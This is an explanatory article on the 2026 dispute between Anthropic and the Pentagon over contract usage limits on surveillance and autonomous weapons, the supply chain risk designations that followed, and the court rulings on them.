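# The August 2026 court ruling against the Trump administration's ban on Anthropic

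## The company, the contract and the law on supply chain risks

On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a US district judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Trump administration had broken the law in its treatment of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Six months earlier the administration had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and forbidden defense contractors to do any business with it. Lin gave her reasons in the 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for public criticism, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to object beforehand. She also found that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, called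 the Department of War by the administration and in the court papers) had no legal basis for the label under the statute it relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252). Anthropic lost one claim outright, about the separation of powers, and some claims against particular agencies.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second statute, and on 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in Pentagon work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, the entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public database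 still listed the case as ongoing.

Both cases arose from a disagreement over two contract terms, the usage limits. They bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. The Pentagon wanted the limits removed, and Anthropic refused.

### Claude in government

Anthropic develops AI models and publishes research on their effects on society. The company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argue for AI safety. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, which is software that has learned patterns in language from enormous datasets and answers much as a person would. With access to tools, Claude can also work as an agent, carrying out tasks with many steps and little direction from its user. Such models sometimes behave in ways their makers did not intend, which is more dangerous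 when nobody is supervising them. Neither side in the San Francisco case disputed any of this.

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon used it in connection with various military operations, according to an April 2026 appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a set of Claude models that Anthropic builds only for national security customers. The public could first read about these models that June, when Nextgov/FCW reported in *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that they could run in top secret environments.

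In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic offered the models for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. The company says they refuse less often than other Claude models when given classified material, and are better at military documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to intelligence work. The Pentagon accessed Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. It is less clear how much the Pentagon came to depend on the models. As plaintiff, Anthropic said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Claude was "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model (one of the most advanced AI systems) and the only one on its classified networks.

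The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top secret facility clearance, which a company needs to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Anthropic's terms had included the usage limits all along. On Lin's reading of the record, the Pentagon identified no potential supply chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

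On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the agreement at the center of the dispute. It made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI agents for a range of military tasks, but Anthropic was not guaranteed the full sum. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement, under which it would build working prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange technical findings with them. It said it already did defense work through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor that had built Claude into its software on classified networks, and Amazon Web Services, whose infrastructure Claude Gov ran on. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches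 of government.

The contract was worth $200 million over two years. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because defense contractors would also have to drop the company.

### How a usage limit works

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude through training, safeguards that run while the model is in use, and contract terms. Claude Gov has less of this protection, and the differences explain much of the later argument about what Anthropic could do to the military.

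Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, using a range of techniques known as alignment. The effects of this training remain wherever the model runs. This is also true of the Claude Gov models, although Anthropic has made them more ready to work with classified material.

The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block requests or change the model's behavior.

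The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into the difference in 2025, when it was using an ordinary commercial model of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. Government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly in the San Francisco case. Lin found no evidence that the agency considered the restrictions malicious or even careless, or that it disliked how Anthropic had resolved the matter.

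The usage limits are part of the contract. Anyone who uses Claude accepts a usage policy that lists applications for which Anthropic says the model is unsuitable or not ready. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platforms was already looser than the commercial one, permitting analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

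A limit of this kind is a promise by the customer. If a military analyst asked Claude Gov to search bulk records on American citizens, the model might refuse, depending on its training, but no software would check the request against the contract, and nobody at Anthropic would see it. The company would have to learn of the breach some other way, and would then have the same remedies as any supplier whose customer breaks a contract.

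Anthropic's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, it has no technical means to open, alter or shut down the model, read users' prompts, or send out a patch as a maker of ordinary software would. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the military uses it. This account comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's own staff, which would ordinarily be a reason for caution, but the government offered no evidence against it.

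Anthropic could therefore still influence what the military gets only when training the next model. The government eventually based its case on this possibility, and it persuaded the appeals court in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, in a passage that Huamani quoted, that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. This fear concerns training, although the two sides had fallen out over purely contractual terms.

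### Section 3252

Congress wrote the law behind the August case to guard against tampering. In 2010 its members worried that the globalization of the computer industry had left the Pentagon's systems and networks open to attack. A Senate committee warned that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code, or other defects, into the systems and components they sold. Congress responded with Section 806 of the 2011 defense authorization act, since renumbered as Section 3252. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

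The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" one of the Pentagon's covered systems to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. The interference may come at any stage, from design and manufacturing to installation and maintenance. The section defines six terms but not "adversary," which leaves room to argue over whether an American supplier can be one. It is also open to argument how much "otherwise subvert" covers beyond sabotage and maliciously introduced functions. Lin read the definition as applying to covert acts and hacks, not to a company's open position on contract terms.

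"Covered systems" are national security systems. *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS), includes information systems used for intelligence, for codes and code-breaking related to national security, for the command and control of forces, for equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and for anything else critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel applications do not count as mission-critical. Systems that are permanently protected because they hold classified information are also covered. The law also covers individual items of information technology that the Pentagon buys for any of these systems, if tampering with the item could put the system at risk.

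Only the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force hold the power. They can use it in three ways. They may exclude a supplier that fails qualification standards meant to reduce supply chain risk. They may exclude one that scores too low on that risk when it bids for a contract or an order. They may also refuse to let a contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or tell the contractor not to consider it. Each action must be part of a purchase for a covered system.

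That makes exclusion a fairly narrow measure, at least on paper. The secretary could tell a company building a command-and-control system to keep Claude out of it. He could not use Section 3252 to stop the same company from using Claude in unrelated work for a private client, or to shut Anthropic out of the Treasury or NASA. Lin noted that the section does not authorize him to control other agencies' purchases or to make all defense contractors drop a supplier.

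Congress allowed the secretary to use this power "only after" completing several steps. First, he must consult procurement officials or other relevant officials in his department. The Pentagon's own rules, in DFARS, are stricter. They require a joint recommendation from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (2020) shows that the statute still included this requirement in 2020. Congress has since reduced the statutory requirement to consultation, but the Pentagon never removed the older one from its regulation.

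The secretary must next determine in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce the supply chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce it. He must then notify the appropriate committees of Congress. The notice must summarize the risk assessment and his reasons, including which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate. A bare statement that no such measures were available would not meet this requirement or let the committees check his reasoning.

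The secretary may also keep his reasons secret if he finds that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. If he does, the supplier cannot contest its exclusion through a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a contract award. In Anthropic's case, the government filed all the documents behind the designation on the San Francisco court's public docket.

None of these steps involves the supplier. When an agency suspends or debars a contractor in the ordinary way, it follows procedures that protect the company, but Congress left these out of Section 3252. Lin supposed that it did so because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process under the US Constitution. The law requires consultation, written findings and notice to Congress instead of a hearing. A domestic company targeted under it depends on officials following those steps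 properly, unless the Constitution entitles the company to more.

### Two cases, and the terms they turn on

Congress passed the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), in 2018. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked it against Anthropic on 3 March 2026, alongside Section 3252. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company challenges a Section 4713 designation directly in the appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

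In San Francisco, Anthropic first sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that applies while the judge decides the case, and Lin granted one on 26 March. Both sides later moved for summary judgment, a final decision without trial that a judge may give when no material fact is in real dispute. Parloff, a writer for the legal publication Lawfare, reported in a live account of the hearing that both sides agreed the written record was enough to decide the case.

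Several of Anthropic's claims rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are unauthorized, procedurally defective or unreasoned. Judges decide such claims mainly by looking at the administrative record, the documents that the agency certifies as the basis of its decision, and asking whether those documents could support the decision. A four-page memorandum in that record contained the Pentagon's entire rationale for designating Anthropic under Section 3252. It was dated 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

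## The contract talks over surveillance and autonomous weapons, autumn 2025 to 26 February 2026

The dispute grew out of talks that Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025 about expanding the Pentagon's use of Claude by adding it to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's three million personnel access to commercial AI models. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* dates the platform's launch to December. The Pentagon's condition was that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Under this any-lawful-use clause, only the law would limit what the military did with the model.

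Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court in Washington, dates the demand to September 2025 and presents it as an abrupt reversal. Anthropic maintained that the Pentagon had until then used Claude Gov without objecting to the usage limits.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, has described a more gradual change. Michael, a former Uber executive and the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and reviewed the existing contracts, some of them from the Biden years. By his account, he found their terms too restrictive and wanted them to be "rational relative to our mission set," as Fine Day Radio quoted him.

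Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept the two usage limits. From 4 December 2025, Michael and Amodei argued about these limits in a long series of emails and exchanged draft contract language.

### The disputed meeting of 4 December 2025

Michael tested the ban on autonomous weapons by posing hypothetical attacks to Anthropic's team. In one, which he described to Pirate Wires, hundreds of drones descend on American troops, too many for any human to stop, and a defense system uses AI to shoot them down with a laser. The team agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the military has 90 seconds to act. Michael recalled the team saying that this might also qualify for an exception, but that he should call each time he needed permission.

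He later put a version of this in a sworn declaration. He stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits.

When *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the exchange, an Anthropic spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said that every draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defense. An NBC News story, reposted by Latest News Todays as *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, cited a person familiar with the matter who similarly said that Anthropic's proposed contract changes in December covered both missile and cyber defense. Reports also differ on the date of the exchange. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's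 showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, places the conversation in January and says it was about an intercontinental ballistic missile.

In both accounts, Anthropic was willing to let Claude help shoot down missiles. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic offered to write that permission into the contract beforehand or wanted a phone call during the attack. The drafts could show what Anthropic proposed in writing, but not what somebody said in a meeting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions apart from the usage limits.

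Michael's wider objection was that, even if Anthropic wrote every exception into the contract, he would have to think of each situation in advance, which he said he could not do. This objection does not depend on the telephone call. A Pentagon official made the same point to Albergotti, saying "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026

On 9 January Hegseth extended the demand to every AI supplier. His six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," and he wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

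The passage that affected Anthropic is under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." In it, Hegseth required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Those 180 days ran until 8 July, so the memorandum did not require a settlement with Anthropic in February, but it probably made a compromise harder. Michael could no longer grant Anthropic its two limits without departing from the secretary's written policy, and other suppliers might then have asked for the same limits.

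The memorandum was one of three on AI and data issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth promised military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and said it "will not be woke," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also announced that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced in early February that it would join too. By 24 February Anthropic, unlike its peers, was still not supplying the new network, according to Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026).

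### Anthropic's case for the two limits

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Claude makes mistakes, and a mistake with a weapon could kill American troops or civilians. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." But he thought current models were too unreliable to power them, and that the controls needed to make up for the lack of trained soldiers' judgment did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept.

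Anthropic's worry about surveillance would grow as models improved. American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal little, but Amodei argued that a powerful model could combine such records into a full picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale, and that this was legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. It did not object to lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

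Two civil liberties groups later supported the surveillance limit in court. ACLU and CDT (2026) asked the appeals court in Washington to accept a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei set out Anthropic's proposed limits in detail. He said they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

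Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values." Scientific American quoted Amodei as supporting national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." The Pentagon did not think a contractor should make such political and moral judgments on its behalf.

### The Pentagon's case for the any-lawful-use clause

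Michael argued that the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. Congress makes the laws, and elected officials and their appointees direct the armed forces within them. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and if one supplier may rule out a lawful use, other suppliers may do the same.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it had any interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic prohibited. He called the clause a "simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from endangering military operations. A senior defense official told the Washington Post that a human would remain involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. These denials did not help the negotiation much, because if the Pentagon had no such plans, it would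 lose little by accepting the limits, and Anthropic would lose little by dropping them.

The Pentagon feared uncertainty in the middle of an operation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI-enabled systems are already part of almost every drone, ship and aircraft that the United States is producing or planning. Officers in many programs might therefore have to ask whether a given use counted as lethal autonomous warfare. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might be defining "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Michael did not think an exception for defensive weapons would solve the problem. In an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." He called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable." Amodei told the Pentagon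 that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation.

The disagreement over surveillance was about what "lawful" covers. In a post that Reason (2026) quoted, Michael wrote that "mass surveillance violating the 4th Amendment" was illegal, and so the Pentagon "would never do it." The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but Amodei was worried about surveillance using data the government had bought, which might not count as a search. Michael's assurance did not cover that. Reason raised a second doubt, that governments sometimes do what the law forbids.

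The law is an equally uncertain safeguard against autonomous weapons. Since 2012, the Pentagon has regulated them through its own directive, which it can revise without asking Congress.

A reader could accept all this and still think that Congress, rather than Anthropic, should close the gaps. Writers at Lawfare, whom Albergotti cited, argued that a defense secretary and a start-up's chief executive should not be settling such rules between them. That criticism applies to both sides, but the Pentagon's position would have left the gaps open until Congress acted.

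### The argument becomes public

In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI that takes up 88 pages of the administrative record. He wrote about surveillance and autonomous weapons, among other subjects, and called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism." On 12 February he discussed the same issues in an interview with the New York Times. Whether the Constitution protected these public statements later became a central question in the lawsuit.

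The capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January added to the mistrust. Anthropic was working for Palantir during the operation, and an Anthropic employee afterwards asked Palantir what part Claude had played. Albergotti reported that a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and informed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. Michael complained in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in an operation he did not name. Neither side disputes that, before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it the company had no objection to that use.

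On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior administration official as saying that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. Axios reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept "all lawful purposes" and was losing patience with Anthropic after months of difficult talks. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a 16 February Axios story headlined "Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment."

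The private correspondence was calmer. Late on 15 February, Amodei wrote to Michael, under the subject line "Thank you for the meeting and next steps," that some of Anthropic's intentions might have got "lost in the back and forth on legal language." Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the opening of that message in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*. Both men complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press, and Amodei objected to senior administration officials' public statements. Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful. They could also be blunt, as when Michael offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles."

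Some observers doubted that the contract terms fully explained the dispute. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic the previous October of "fear-mongering" to get favorable regulation, and in January Amodei compared the administration's policy on exporting AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that it was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue." The Next Web also raised a possible conflict of interest, because Michael's financial disclosures showed that he had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor. None of this proves what motivated the Pentagon's demand, which Hegseth applied to all suppliers.

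### The ultimatum of 24 February

On Tuesday 24 February, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth at his invitation to discuss the two limits. Heck later described the meeting in a sworn statement, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said nothing to suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

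Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Press accounts of the meeting varied. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes a senior defense official who said it was "not warm and fuzzy at all," and cites another source who remembered it as cordial. One person close to the discussion mentioned only a threat to cancel the $200 million contract to Michigan Public (2026). A Pentagon official told Albergotti that Hegseth would both compel Anthropic to supply Claude and label the company a risk.

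Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Among other powers, it allows the president to require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. President Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. The act is usually used to give the government priority over other customers, which would not have helped the Pentagon, because it already had Claude and wanted different terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that experts disagreed about whether the act could be used to change those terms. Albergotti expected that Anthropic might challenge the act's application to software, but he still thought compulsion was the most likely outcome.

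Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory," since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The threats are partly compatible, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. Before the meeting, a defense official had told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now." But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have increased the danger. The threat of compulsion makes more sense as a way to get the contract terms he wanted.

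### Amodei's refusal of 26 February

The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight, before Amodei replied publicly. Anthropic found "virtually no progress" in it. A spokesperson told Fortune that the draft was presented as a compromise but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will." Amodei told Michael that the wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines."

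On Thursday 26 February he published his statement. Much of it described what Anthropic had done for national security, including giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He acknowledged that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He then argued for the two limits and answered Hegseth: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

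Amodei still hoped to keep the contract. He wrote that the Pentagon was entitled to choose contractors closer to its vision. If it dropped Anthropic, he wrote, the company would help it change suppliers without disrupting military operations. He said Claude would remain available, with the two limits in place, for as long as the Pentagon needed it.

Michael responded that night on X, accusing Amodei of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the military personally. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Post that the Pentagon should simply cancel the contract.

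## The ban and the designation, 27 February to early March 2026

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline expired, President Trump announced on Truth Social that the entire federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with his own post on X at 5:14 p.m., 14 minutes after the deadline, according to *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (Wolff, Das and colleagues, 2026), a court brief for four technology associations. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

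Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and hire another supplier. Lin later reviewed three actions that went further: Trump's post (the presidential directive), Hegseth's post (the Hegseth directive), and the formal designation under Section 3252, dated 3 March, which Anthropic received on 4 March.

### The presidential directive

Trump directed "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and wrote that the government "will not do business with them again!" He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Agencies "like the Department of War" would have six months to phase out Anthropic's products. If the company was unhelpful during that time, Trump wrote, he would force it to comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences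 to follow."

The dispute had been about one department's contract, but Trump's order had no end date and covered agencies that had no part in the dispute and did no military work. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 26 March, Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer use Claude to design its website. Trump cited no statute, and Section 3252 could not have supported an order that broad. But Anthropic failed to show that he had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin found Trump's order unlawful on other grounds.

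Trump's post also left it unclear which agencies had six months to stop. The Pentagon clearly did, but civilian agencies could read the post as an order to stop immediately, and several did so that day.

### The Hegseth directive

In his post, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangers from AI. He wrote that Anthropic's true objective was to seize "veto power" over military operations. He promised that the "ideological whims of Big Tech" would never hold American troops hostage,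 and said his decision was final.

Lin called the ban on contractors a secondary boycott because it put pressure on Anthropic through the companies that did business with it. The ban went further beyond ending a contract than anything else the government did. A company that used Claude to answer customers' questions could no longer work for the military, even if its chatbot had nothing to do with defense.

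Taken literally, the order would also have prevented the transition it called for. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, to allow a "seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service," but the Pentagon got Claude through contractors such as Palantir, which he had just forbidden to deal with Anthropic.

Rather than defend the ban, the government's lawyers agreed at a hearing on 24 March that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors for using Anthropic in unrelated work. By their account, only the formal designation changed anyone's legal position. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defense contracts.

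However, Hegseth never withdrew the post, and the government would not agree to a court order against the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without any formal step by quietly denying further contracts to companies that ignored it. Until the hearing, contractors deciding whether to keep Claude had to weigh a cabinet secretary's public order against their lawyers' doubts that he had the authority to issue it.

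### The letters of 4 March

The Pentagon produced the formal designation in two working days. Michael's memorandum, dated Monday 2 March, gave the reasons, including Anthropic's refusal to drop the usage limits and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." On Tuesday the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the chief information officer recommended the designation, and Hegseth made it. He also sent six identical notices to congressional committees.

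Talks with Anthropic had continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That day Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated 3 March.

In one letter, Hegseth invoked Section 3252. He wrote that using Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's covered systems presented a supply chain risk and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce it. He gave no facts to support this. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date, although Anthropic had 30 days to appeal. Hegseth did not mention either post or explain how an immediate exclusion was consistent with six more months of service. Anthropic saw the documents behind the decision only after it sued.

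This designation had a much narrower legal reach than either post. It excluded Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, only from purchases for national security systems. At the March hearing, the government's counsel agreed that a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license when writing software for such a system.

The designation barred Anthropic from competing for defense work on national security systems and from supplying the companies that won it. If the Pentagon had only canceled its own contract with Anthropic, the company could still have done both. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

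Hegseth's other letter invoked Section 4713. This designation applied to all of Anthropic's products and services and to all Pentagon purchases, according to Wolff and colleagues. The rules that implement it cover anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, so a contractor writing military software with Claude Code might violate this designation while complying with the other. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Section 4713 designation in September.

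The Pentagon announced on Thursday 5 March that it had "officially informed Anthropic leadership" that the company and its products were a supply chain risk, "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026).

### The order to remove Claude within 180 days

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dated Davies's memorandum 5 March, but 6 March is more probable. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the first report on the memorandum, gives that date, as does the trade associations' brief. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), published after Reuters had seen a copy, also gives 6 March.

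Davies's order covered "all DoW systems and networks," not only national security systems. She told officials to start with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. They also had to remove Anthropic from the lists and marketplaces through which the Pentagon buys technology. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had until the end of the 180 days to certify in writing that they no longer used Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

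Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances." The activity had to be critical to a mission and directly support national security operations, with "no viable alternative" to Claude. The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper he expected "a flurry of waiver requests," because most suppliers would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. They might not know whether their software included open-source code from Anthropic.

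The military also faced a difficulty because it was using Claude in the war with Iran. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarize them faster than a human analyst could. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving those operations to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (17 March 2026).

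Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September, but on 2 April Davies issued a second memorandum that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense, which obtained the second memorandum, found it almost identical to the first, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." She may have dropped the phrase because Lin had suspended the Section 3252 designation a week earlier, though the Section 4713 designation was still in force.

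The order took months to pass down the chain of command. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, to leave time for paperwork before the Pentagon's deadline.

### What the agencies did

Civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon. On the evening of Trump's post or soon after, the General Services Administration announced that it "stands with the President in rejecting attempts to politicize" national security work. It told other agencies that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform for government use of AI. This cut Anthropic off from possible sales to agencies that used the platform.

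The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. At the State Department, officials received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub[contractor]." The explanation was "[p]er POTUS" (the president). On Saturday 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

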